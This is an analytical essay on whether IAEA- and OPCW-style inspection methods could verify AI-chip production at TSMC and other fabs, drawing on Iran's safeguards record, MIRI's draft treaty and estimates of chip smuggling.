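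Iran's concern about future inspections is more persuasive. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report on the damaged facilities and the uranium they held. An accurate report would show the IAEA where the surviving uranium is, and Iran fears that Israel or the United States would then bomb it. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran would "not accept being bombed" while having to provide such details, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. In November 2026 the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to assure Iran that inspectors would try to protect its confidential information.

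Iran still has a legal duty to report. But a state that expects to be attacked has a reason to hide its material even if it has no plan to build a bomb, so its secrecy is harder to interpret. It may also build in places that are harder to reach. Eslami said Iran had put sites underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

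The attacks probably damaged the plants far more than the uranium. Grossi called the attacks "devastating" and said they had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire a weapon, but added that a country with enough knowledge could rebuild. The 60 percent stock probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Before the attacks, inspectors knew the size of that stock to within a few kilograms. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich it further, but because of the attacks and Iran's response, inspectors no longer knew where it was.

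### The warning that governments had

Defenders of inspection can point out that it gave governments nearly six years' notice of Iran's buildup. From July 2019 to June 2025, the IAEA reported, usually every three months, on Iran's growing uranium stock, higher enrichment levels and restrictions on access. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent took more than four years to reach 440.9 kg. It grew on average by enough for another bomb about every five months, and inspectors measured it as it grew.

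Governments used some of that time badly. In September 2021 Western powers dropped a planned resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* recounts. Their motives were reasonable, since they hoped to revive the 2015 deal and keep the remaining cameras. But Iran could trade a little access for a delay while it continued to enrich uranium, and it removed many of the cameras the following year anyway.

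Governments could also accept the inspectors' reports and still disagree about what Iran intended. Inspectors could measure the uranium, but before the June 2025 attacks the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. One government could see the stockpile as preparation for a bomb, while another saw it as leverage in negotiations.

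The 2015 deal's weakness was that its extra monitoring depended on Iran's continued consent, which Iran withdrew once it was no longer getting the sanctions relief it had been promised. Inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying when the United States left the deal, and they reported the violations that followed, so it is hard to blame the loss of the deal's limits on poor inspection.

Talks resumed in February 2026, and Grossi attended rounds in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By then Iran had kept inspectors away from its most sensitive uranium for more than eight months, so any agreement would have had to start by finding out how much was left.

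## Are AI chip plants few and hard to hide in the same way?

Plants that make advanced AI chips are about as rare as enrichment plants and would be much harder to hide. A secret chip plant would be far larger than a centrifuge hall and would need machines that only one company sells. But millions of finished chips are already in use in ordinary data centres, where inspectors at the plants would not see them.

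### From design to finished chip

Making an AI chip involves four main stages. A company, usually Nvidia, designs the circuits. A fab prints them onto silicon wafers in about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. An advanced packaging plant then joins the processor and the HBM, and the finished chip is tested and installed in a server.

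Designing chips takes engineers and computers but no plant, so verification that relies on there being few sites would start with the fabs, the plants where chips are made. Most fabs that make AI processors belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. TSMC names each process after a length in nanometres (nm), such as 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more computing into the same area, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

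### How many plants there are

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI systems much smarter than people. The treaty would let states keep making AI chips, but inspectors would track every new one from the fab to a declared data centre. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to an estimate in the treaty's notes. According to the same notes, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

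That is still about right for the 5 nm process. TSMC's 4 nm process is a version of it, so two sites qualify: Tainan in Taiwan and Phoenix in Arizona. But AI chips can also be made with newer processes, and one site can hold several fabs. The table combines Tom's Hardware and Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. A phase is a separately equipped part of a site, roughly equivalent to one fab.

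| TSMC site | Process | Working phases, late 2026 | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 5 nm and 3 nm | 8 | At least one more 3 nm fab, in the first half of 2028 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 4 nm | 1 | 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027, and two more phases under construction |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | 2 nm | 2 | Possibly a third phase |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | 1 to 3 | A fourth phase |

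TSMC therefore has four sites with 12 to 14 working phases, depending on whether two new phases at Kaohsiung started on schedule. Counting plants that use the older 7 nm process would add more. Nvidia used that process for the A100, an AI chip from 2020. The process still brought in 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

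TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists six of its largest fabs in Taiwan, while TSMC's annual report lists four. The two missing from the annual report may be those in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, where 2 nm production began only in late 2025. A treaty would have to define a plant as a site, a building or a production line. It could leave out TSMC's two fabs in China, which, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026), make 16 nm and 28 nm chips.

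Intel and Samsung can also make advanced processors. Intel has a fab in Arizona with a capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with the roughly 90,000 that Tom's Hardware expected from TSMC's 2 nm fabs by the end of 2026. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and is also one of the three main HBM makers, along with South Korea's SK Hynix and the US company Micron.

TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants in six places in Taiwan. Their locations are public, since TSMC (2025) gives investors the street addresses. TSMC is still planning its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so wafers made in Phoenix have to be packaged elsewhere to become finished AI chips.

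China has a separate production chain. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes a network of fabs around the company. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites the Institute for Progress' estimates of 2026 production in Nvidia B300 equivalents: 6.89 million chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American figure presumably includes chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies.

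SemiAnalysis expected that Huawei could make millions of chips in a year before a shortage of HBM limited production. The Institute for Progress estimate is closer to this than it looks, because Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the institute's figures correspond to between 0.3 million and 1.3 million Huawei chips.

Huawei's output is only about 1 to 2 percent of the American total, which makes it a weak competitor. It would still matter a great deal to inspectors, because tens of thousands of powerful chips are enough for a large AI project. Under a treaty that covered only TSMC, inspectors could therefore monitor around 90 percent of advanced production and still miss a serious violation.

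### How chip plants compare with the other two

| | Enrichment plants | Schedule 1 facilities | AI chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the sites are few | Cost, difficulty and export controls | A treaty limit | Cost, difficulty, export controls and a single supplier of the key machine |
| Smallest useful secret plant | About 1,250 centrifuges for one bomb a year | A laboratory for an assassination, or a factory for an arsenal | A complete fab, with access to HBM and packaging |
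| Visibility | Low: a modest building that uses little power | Low: ordinary chemical equipment | High: a very large building with heavy power use and rare machines |
| What a diverted unit is worth | One significant quantity (SQ) may be enough for a bomb | A few kilograms could kill many people | One chip is worth little, but a thousand could break the draft treaty's training limit |
| Product already outside the plants | Mostly material that needs more processing | Small legal stocks, and perhaps hidden weapons | Millions of finished chips |

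A single stolen chip would be of little use to a cheating state. Analysts usually compare chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would also ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than developers used for some models near the frontier in August 2025. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, so 1,000 would take about 12 days.

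A thousand chips are a tiny part of a fab's output. One wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H100's, and fabs often handle wafers in batches of 25, so one batch could yield up to 1,500 processors before defects. That is about 0.03 percent of a month's production at a fab that makes 90,000 wafers a month. A state that diverted the batch would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging plant to turn the processors into usable chips. The diversion would also leave a gap in the inspectors' records, because they can count wafers one by one.

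Competing with the leading AI developers would take far more than one batch, since the largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of diversion inspectors could tolerate therefore depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. For nuclear material, the physics of a bomb sets a rough minimum for how much is needed to build one.

### Could a state build a fab in secret?

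A state cannot shrink a fab in proportion to the number of chips it wants. A thousand processors might need only 20 to 40 wafers, but each wafer would still go through thousands of steps on many kinds of machine. If any kind is missing, the fab produces nothing. A centrifuge plant is much easier to scale down because it consists mostly of identical machines, so a state can install only as many as it needs.

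The hardest machine to obtain is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to print very fine circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Each is about the size of a bus and draws roughly a megawatt of electricity, more than 30 times the average power that modern centrifuges need to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year. A fab also has hundreds of other machines.

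A state that smuggled in an EUV machine would still need spare parts and engineers who know how to maintain it, and its fab would need a steady supply of pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. The state could stockpile some supplies for a short production run, but it would be harder to replace a broken part that only ASML's suppliers make, or to solve production problems without outside help.

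Investigators would also have time to notice a plant while it was being built. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Copying an existing process might be quicker, but building the plant is still slow. At TSMC's new site in Taichung, workers started on the foundations in late 2025, and TrendForce reports that full-scale production is due in the second half of 2028. That schedule is nearly three years long, even though TSMC is the most experienced company in the business and has no need to hide the work.

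The cost would also be hard to conceal. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more plants, which works out to up to $25 billion each. By comparison, Iraq spent more than $3 billion on its entire secret nuclear programme over about a decade.

MIRI's notes conclude that the AI chip supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar judgment and suggests that international rules and rewards for whistleblowers may be enough to detect a secret supply chain. This is plausible for the newest chips because a state would have to involve many companies and specialists.

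*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, argues that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are too large and complex to hide today. But if smaller amounts of computing became dangerous, a state could use simpler chips, which it could feasibly make in a secret fab. Better AI methods make this more likely because they let developers get the same capability from less computing.

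The Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV. It uses older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and have to expose some layers several times to print fine patterns. This takes longer and causes more defects. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. By that measure, about 1,670 of them would replace a thousand H100s.

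With older equipment, the state would not need the rarest machine, but it would still need a large and complicated fab. It would also have to make, power and house more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that even a simpler fab would be larger and easier to detect than the secret data centre using its chips. Investigators would therefore probably have trouble finding hidden data centres before they had trouble finding hidden fabs.

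A state that already has advanced fabs could make undeclared AI chips in a declared fab, alongside legal processors for phones or laptops, which would be easier than building a secret fab. TSMC's 3 nm process uses 85 to 90 percent of the same machines as its 5 nm process, so inspectors could tell little from a fab's equipment about which products it is making. Secretly making AI chips in a declared fab resembles feeding undeclared uranium into a declared enrichment plant, and only inspectors inside the fab would be likely to catch it.

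### Can inspectors watch the toolmakers instead?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting EUV machines and wafers, and watching for new fab construction. Inspectors did something similar in Iran, monitoring the workshops that made centrifuge parts until Iran ended the arrangement in 2021.

EUV machines should be much easier to track than centrifuge rotors. ASML ships only a few dozen a year, and its engineers help customers install and maintain them. An inspectorate could plausibly register every EUV machine in the world and check that each was still at its registered site. It could not do this for centrifuges, because many workshops can make the parts and a state can assemble thousands of machines in secret.

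The register would not cover DUV machines, which are far more common and which ASML and its Japanese competitors have sold for decades, including to China. It would also depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and every country with an EUV machine. It would lose much of its value if another company learned to make EUV machines.

That may already be happening. A Reuters investigation, summarised by Semafor, found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The project aims to produce working chips by 2028. As in A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco, people with inside knowledge took a closely held technology to another country.

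The prototype weakens the claim that nobody can copy the supply chain, but not the claim that copying it in secret is hard. A state with a large chip industry backed the project, and reporters exposed it before it had made a working chip. A prototype also has to become reliable enough to run day and night in a factory. If China succeeds, however, inspectors would have to monitor a second toolmaker, which they could do only with China's consent.

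*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that export controls can at best slow China's efforts to build its own chips. Nuclear export controls had the same limit in India.

MIRI's draft treaty restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips for this reason. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips, which usually have a useful life of only a few years. To buy the equipment, they would need unanimous consent from an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China. MIRI worries that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw with the plants intact. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, because a member can build enrichment plants legally and then leave.

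### Chips that have already left the plant

Even perfect monitoring of fabs would not reveal what had happened to chips made earlier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

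Buyers got chips that had left the plants legally and resold them, so nobody had to build a secret fab or remove chips from TSMC. By the median estimate, there were enough of these chips for 660 groups of a thousand H100s, and each group could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in 12 days.

These figures show what happens when nobody tracks chips after they are sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American controls include no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. MIRI's tracking system would add such a check for new chips and should make smuggling them much harder, but it could not find chips that had already disappeared.

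Under a separate rule for existing chips, the draft treaty would give each member 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and put it in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find groups of 100,000 easily and groups of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about groups of 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By their figures, inspectors could miss a group large enough to break the training limit within two weeks.

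The nuclear and chemical regimes face this problem on a smaller scale. A state would have to reprocess most of the nuclear material that the IAEA inspects before using it in a bomb. An AI chip needs only a server, electricity and cooling. The chemical convention required states to destroy their weapons, so only small legal stocks should remain. MIRI's draft would let states keep most of their AI chips and use them under supervision.

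Hidden chips would matter less over time because chips fail or become obsolete. If a fifth of them dropped out of use each year, about a third would be left after five years. Weapons-grade uranium lasts far longer. But the later a treaty starts, the more untracked chips there would be. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI chips in 2026 as in 2022, so each year without tracking adds far more chips than the early years did.

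### How long will the plants stay few?

Unlike Schedule 1 facilities, chip plants are not legally limited in number, and demand is pushing the number up. In May 2026, TSMC had 18 new fabs and advanced packaging plants under construction or recently begun, according to *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026). By October, TSMC's C.C. Wei was describing nearly 25 projects worldwide, as Wallstreetcn reported, and the company was considering Texas for another site.

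TSMC also has reasons to spread out. Making 2 nm chips in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung reduces the risk that one earthquake or power failure will stop all production. Governments want plants at home for similar reasons. TSMC will have six advanced sites instead of four if it opens Taichung and a planned 3 nm fab in Kumamoto, Japan.

Six sites would still be manageable, since the IAEA has 20 enrichment plants under safeguards. Inspectors would face a bigger change if China developed its own complete supply chain, because foreign suppliers could no longer tell them how much equipment Chinese fabs had. Ansari warns that there is less and less time to use this kind of control while chip manufacturing is still concentrated enough for it. Some tools a treaty might use, such as meters built into chips, could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. By then, many plants now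 under construction will be running.

A treaty could replace the market's limits with legal ones. MIRI's draft would do this in part, by restricting equipment sales and stopping AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. But it doesn't limit the number of plants or their capacity. A cap like the one on Schedule 1 facilities would be hard to agree on, because the legal demand for AI chips is very large.

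The plants also serve many customers who have nothing to do with a treaty on AI. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its *Company Profile*. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphones accounted for 21 percent of its revenue and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, for 68 percent.

MIRI replies in its notes that monitoring would have little effect on other products, because inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of HBM and specialised circuits. Those features should distinguish them from phone processors. MIRI acknowledges that the distinction may become less clear as designs change, and TSMC says newer AI systems are also increasing demand for general-purpose processors in data centres.

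Even if inspectors could identify every AI chip, a government would hesitate to halt a plant while they looked for a missing batch, because most of the chips would be going to lawful buyers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still passes through TSMC's factories. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, or about $500 million a day. One day's revenue was several times what the OPCW spends in a year.

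## What would inspecting chip plants take from each regime?

Inspectors at chip plants could reuse most of the methods that nuclear inspectors have developed. In an appendix to his study of nuclear verification, Baker outlines a design that includes declarations, building checks, cameras, gate monitoring and random sampling of finished chips. He presents it as evidence that inspectors could keep reliable accounts of AI chips with methods states have accepted before, not as a policy recommendation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. Neither assessment has been tested in practice, since no treaty has yet sent inspectors into a fab to count AI chips.

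### Declaring the plant and checking the building

Inspection would start with a declaration, as it does at an enrichment plant or a single small-scale facility (SSSF). In Baker's design, each state tells an international body the locations, technical details and unique identifiers of its AI chips and chip-making machines.

Inspectors would learn less from this declaration about a fab than about the other plants. They can estimate an enrichment plant's capacity from its centrifuges and an SSSF's from its reaction vessels. A fab's capacity is measured in wafers, and the same machines can make phone processors in one batch and AI processors in the next. A fab that declared 20,000 wafers a month could be making anywhere from no AI chips to more than a million. The state would therefore have to declare the fab's products as well as its capacity.

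Many of the declarations would have to come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan nevertheless lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's fabs. This precedent is harder to copy because the draft treaty would let China veto decisions by the body that sent inspectors into TSMC's plants. China has a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors but no veto there.

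Inspectors would next compare the building with its declared design. Baker wants them to look for secret rooms and undeclared machines, much as nuclear inspectors look for hidden feed points. This should work well for finding bus-sized EUV lithography machines but badly for detecting a change of product. A lithography machine prints circuits from a set of patterned plates called masks, each about 15 centimetres across. The operator can switch products by changing the masks and machine settings without altering the building, whereas at an enrichment plant inspectors may be able to see a change in the pipework.

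Inspectors would therefore have to check the chips as well as the plant. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests verifying that a fab makes only authorised designs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a small group of experts from each country reviews the designs and tests a few randomly chosen chips against them. The main purpose is to confirm that the chips contain monitoring features, but the same test could confirm which designs the fab is making. It would not reveal a batch that the operator kept out of the sampling.

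### Counting wafers in and chips out

Baker suggests catching a fab that under-reports its production by fitting instruments to the machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases and watching its gate. Wafers are discrete objects, so in principle inspectors can count every one that enters. Counting becomes harder once the fab turns each wafer into dozens of processors, of which only a share, called the yield, works.

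A hypothetical fab processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 AI processors on each, so it prints 1.2 million processors a month. The company reports a yield of 70 percent, but the true figure is 71 percent, and inspectors cannot tell the difference.

| Hypothetical month | What the company reports | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Processors printed | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Working processors | 840,000 | 852,000 |
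| Rejects | 360,000 | 348,000 |
| Processors secretly removed | 0 | 12,000 |

An uncertainty of one percentage point in the yield could therefore let a plant's operator hide 12,000 working processors a month, or 144,000 a year. As with the measurement error in Rokkasho's plutonium accounts, the possible loss grows with the plant's output. Counting the wafers more carefully does not reduce this uncertainty. Yields also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, especially when a process is new, so a slightly low figure would not look suspicious.

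But nobody at Rokkasho knows exactly how much plutonium is in the pipes, while a chip company knows how many of its processors work because it tests them electrically and records the results. Inspectors are uncertain because they don't have those results, and they can remove most of that uncertainty by counting the rejects too.

Inspectors could track each processor individually by its wafer and its position on that wafer. The example fab would then have to account for 1.2 million processors each month. Each one would have to be in a finished chip, in storage or on a list of items destroyed under supervision. The company in the example would have only 348,000 rejects to show for the 360,000 in its records. The yield would no longer matter, because inspectors would be looking for the 12,000 missing processors whether or not they worked.

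MIRI's draft treaty would count broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and would require permission to sell parts salvaged from them. This caution is sensible because a defective processor may still be useful. Manufacturers often switch off a few faulty circuits and sell the processor as a lesser model.

A cheating company might fill the gap with 12,000 worthless pieces of silicon. Inspectors would not have to test all the rejects to notice. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check at random:

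n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of false items and N is the total. With 12,000 fakes among 360,000 rejects, checking 68 rejects would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of picking at least one fake. With only 1,000 fakes, they would have to check about 830 for the same chance. Both results hold only if inspectors recognise every fake they test.

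Inspectors could still miss processors made from wafers that the fab never recorded, because those processors would have no identities that inspectors could find missing. At a 70 percent yield, 24 such wafers would supply about a thousand working processors. Inspectors would need to match wafer purchases with production closely enough to notice 24 missing wafers out of 20,000, and account for every wafer that the fab broke or used for testing.

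*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes giving every AI-capable chip a unique identifier. A processor that doesn't work may be unable to transmit an electronic identifier, so it would need a physical mark or a reliable record of its position on the wafer. The packaging plant would then have to link that mark or record to the finished chip.

Inspectors could also check the chip count at the packaging stage by comparing the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with the chips produced, as chemical inspectors compare precursors with product. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring HBM production as well as packaging, testing and server assembly. If each chip needed six stacks of HBM, a state that secretly finished 12,000 chips would have to hide the use of 72,000 stacks.

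### How many missing chips would matter?

Nuclear inspectors compare any gap in a plant's material accounts with the significant quantity (SQ). Chips have no agreed equivalent, and the figures in published proposals vary widely.

| Number of chips | Proposed by | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | The most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility |
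| 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Possible minimum sizes for a monitored data centre, with no choice made among them |
| 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, used for a year | Baker | An assumed requirement for a serious violation |

The hypothetical loss of 12,000 chips a month would exceed the bottom of Baker's range in the first month and the top in the ninth. It is 750 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Whether a 1 percent uncertainty is tolerable therefore depends on which threshold governments adopt, and they have not yet decided.

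They would also have to revise the number as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed nearly that fast.

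A state might also divide its chips among several sites. The same work estimates that a state could probably hide groups of 5,000 chips, and that 20 such groups might work together as one system of 100,000. An inspectorate that ignored every loss below 10,000 chips could miss each of these groups.

Inspectors would need a timeliness goal too. MIRI's draft sets a training limit that, by its figures, 12,000 H100s could reach in about a day. The state would first have to package the processors, build servers and connect them, so inspectors would have longer than a day. But if they balanced the accounts only once a year, as at an enrichment plant, they would probably be too late.

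### Cameras, seals and surprise visits

Seals would work well at some stages of chip production. Inspectors could check a box of finished chips once, seal it and treat it as a single item, as nuclear inspectors do with a cylinder of uranium. They could also seal blank wafers in storage, rejects awaiting destruction and the wafers that TSMC sends from Arizona to be packaged elsewhere. They could not seal wafers in production, because each one has to pass through thousands of steps.

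Cameras have a similar limit. Baker would use them in transit and in storage, where they could show somebody moving a box. Inside an advanced fab, automated carriers move wafers between machines in closed containers, so a camera would mostly record identical boxes. The fab's own software records what is in each one. Inspectors could ask for a copy of that data, but they would depend on the operator's system, as they do for many of the tanks at Rokkasho, and would need independent checks that nobody had altered the data.

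Unannounced visits would give inspectors such a check. The Hexapartite rules let them into a cascade hall within two hours, which is too short for an operator to rebuild altered pipework. A chip plant's operator could hide a set of masks in that time, but would have more trouble hiding the wafers, because an advanced fab takes roughly three months to finish one. If inspectors made 12 visits at random times over a year, the chance of no visit during a particular three-month period would be about 3 percent.

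Besides access to the building, inspectors would need equipment that automatically reads the code on every container of wafers and compares it with the production record. Random sampling works well for detecting fake rejects, but it is impractical for finding a single hidden batch. The example fab would have about 60,000 wafers in production at once, in 2,400 containers of 25, and inspectors would have to check 2,160 containers to have a 90 percent chance of finding one that was undeclared.

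Access to a fab would also expose different secrets than access to a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge plant's most sensitive parts sit inside closed casings, and inspectors mainly need to see the pipes outside. A fab's secrets, including the choice of machines, the order of the steps, the settings and customers' chip designs, are spread across the whole production line. An experienced engineer might learn something useful just by walking through. The governments most likely to demand inspections, the United States and China, are also the main rivals in the industry.

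New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country covered the warheads with a soft material that hid their technical features but not their number. Baker treats this as a precedent for letting inspectors near sensitive equipment. In a chip plant, inspectors could read the codes on closed wafer containers without opening them or seeing the machine settings.

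### Watching the gate, as at Votkinsk

American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk avoided most of these problems because they could not enter the factory. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could weigh all vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them. The Soviet Union gave up few manufacturing secrets, and the inspectors did not need to understand how the plant worked.

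Under that arrangement, inspectors could ignore cars because no banned missile would fit in one. But a person can carry a container of 25 wafers, which could hold up to 1,500 processors, so guards at a fab would have to search every van and bag, including those of thousands of employees and contractors. Scher and colleagues also note that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does, so an X-ray might reveal a box of processors without showing whether they were for phones or AI.

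Monitoring a fab's gate could give good assurance that the fab was not secretly expanding, but much weaker assurance that no chips were leaving. Baker would have inspectors watch for undeclared chip-making machines and their parts going in, and an EUV machine is as easy to spot as a missile.

The Votkinsk inspections also came from an agreement between two countries that inspected each other. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members were about ten times as likely as bilateral ones to use inspectors from an international institution. MIRI's draft would combine the two approaches, with a technical body coordinating inspections and the United States and China also checking each other's compliance independently.

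### Following the chips after they leave

Once a chip has an identifier, inspectors can look for it later. Baker proposes that they choose identifiers at random from a data centre's list and ask the operator to show them those chips. To prevent the operator from claiming that a missing chip had just left for another site, Baker would require data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Enrichment plants that use the electronic "mailbox" hold cylinders on site for the same reason.

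The number of chips to check could be manageable. The example fab makes about 10 million working processors a year. If 10,000 of them had gone missing after sale, inspectors would need to ask for about 2,300 to have a 90 percent chance of discovering the loss. If only 1,000 were missing, they would need about 23,000 for the same chance. Baker assumes a far larger world stock of 2.5 billion chips and calculates that it would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year.

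MIRI's draft would also require states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. For international shipments, the sender and the receiver would both report to the technical body. The OPCW compares the sender's and receiver's reports for Schedule 1 transfers, but those transfers are few. There would be far more chip shipments, so the system would have to match serial numbers automatically and leave only the unexplained cases to people.

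The nuclear regime offers a partial model for the register. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. One equivalent is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant sends the IAEA. Krawec considers this idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

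### How much inspection ten plants would need

Ten chip plants would need 790 person-days of inspection (PDIs) a year at Brookhaven's nuclear planning value for a centrifuge enrichment plant, or 9,350 at its value for a large reprocessing plant. Neither value was derived for chip plants, so these totals give only a sense of scale.

| Ten hypothetical chip plants | Enrichment-plant rate | Reprocessing-plant rate |
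|---|---|---|
| PDIs per plant per year | 79 | 935 |
| PDIs for all ten | 790 | 9,350 |
| Inspectors needed, at the IAEA's 1993 workload | About 19 | About 228 |
| Annual cost in 1993 prices | About $6 million | About $75 million |

The lower figure is based on occasional visits, which might be realistic if automatic equipment tracked every wafer and inspectors came mainly to test the equipment and examine samples. The higher figure might not cover a constant presence, because the reprocessing rate is based on 200 operating days a year and a fab runs all year. One inspector on each of three daily shifts would take 1,095 person-days of inspection a year at each plant. The thirty resident inspectors at Votkinsk spent nearly 11,000 person-days a year beside a single factory, though not all of that time was on duty.

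The figure of ten plants is also a round number. TSMC's four advanced fab sites and 11 packaging plants already total 15, which would raise the range to 1,185–14,025 PDIs. Plants run by Intel, Samsung, SMIC and the memory makers would add more.

Interrupting production could cost more than employing the inspectors. Baker calculates that checking AI chips would disrupt about 0.006 percent of world economic output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear safeguards, though he stresses that these approximations are extremely rough. His figure for AI chips covers those in data centres and assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. If they can't, he warns, costs could be much higher.

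Hiring inspectors might also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A fab inspectorate would need chip engineers more than AI engineers, but it would still have to compete for them with a booming industry.

### Could a production cap work?

A capacity limit as tight as the SSSF's would not work for a fab. The example fab could process enough wafers for a thousand working processors in less than an hour. A fab small enough to make that violation slow would be useless to ordinary customers.

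MIRI's draft includes a different kind of cap. Its executive council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. This is meant to stop a country from building up a large stock and then leaving the treaty. The cap would limit how much computing power the country had at breakout, but inspectors would still need the full accounts to find 1,000 chips missing from a lawful output of millions.

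Scher and colleagues also consider banning the production of new AI chips. Diversion would be less of a risk, but the world would lose the benefits of those chips. Inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were making only other products. They could more easily verify that a fab had stopped all production, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests doing with satellite images and electricity monitoring.

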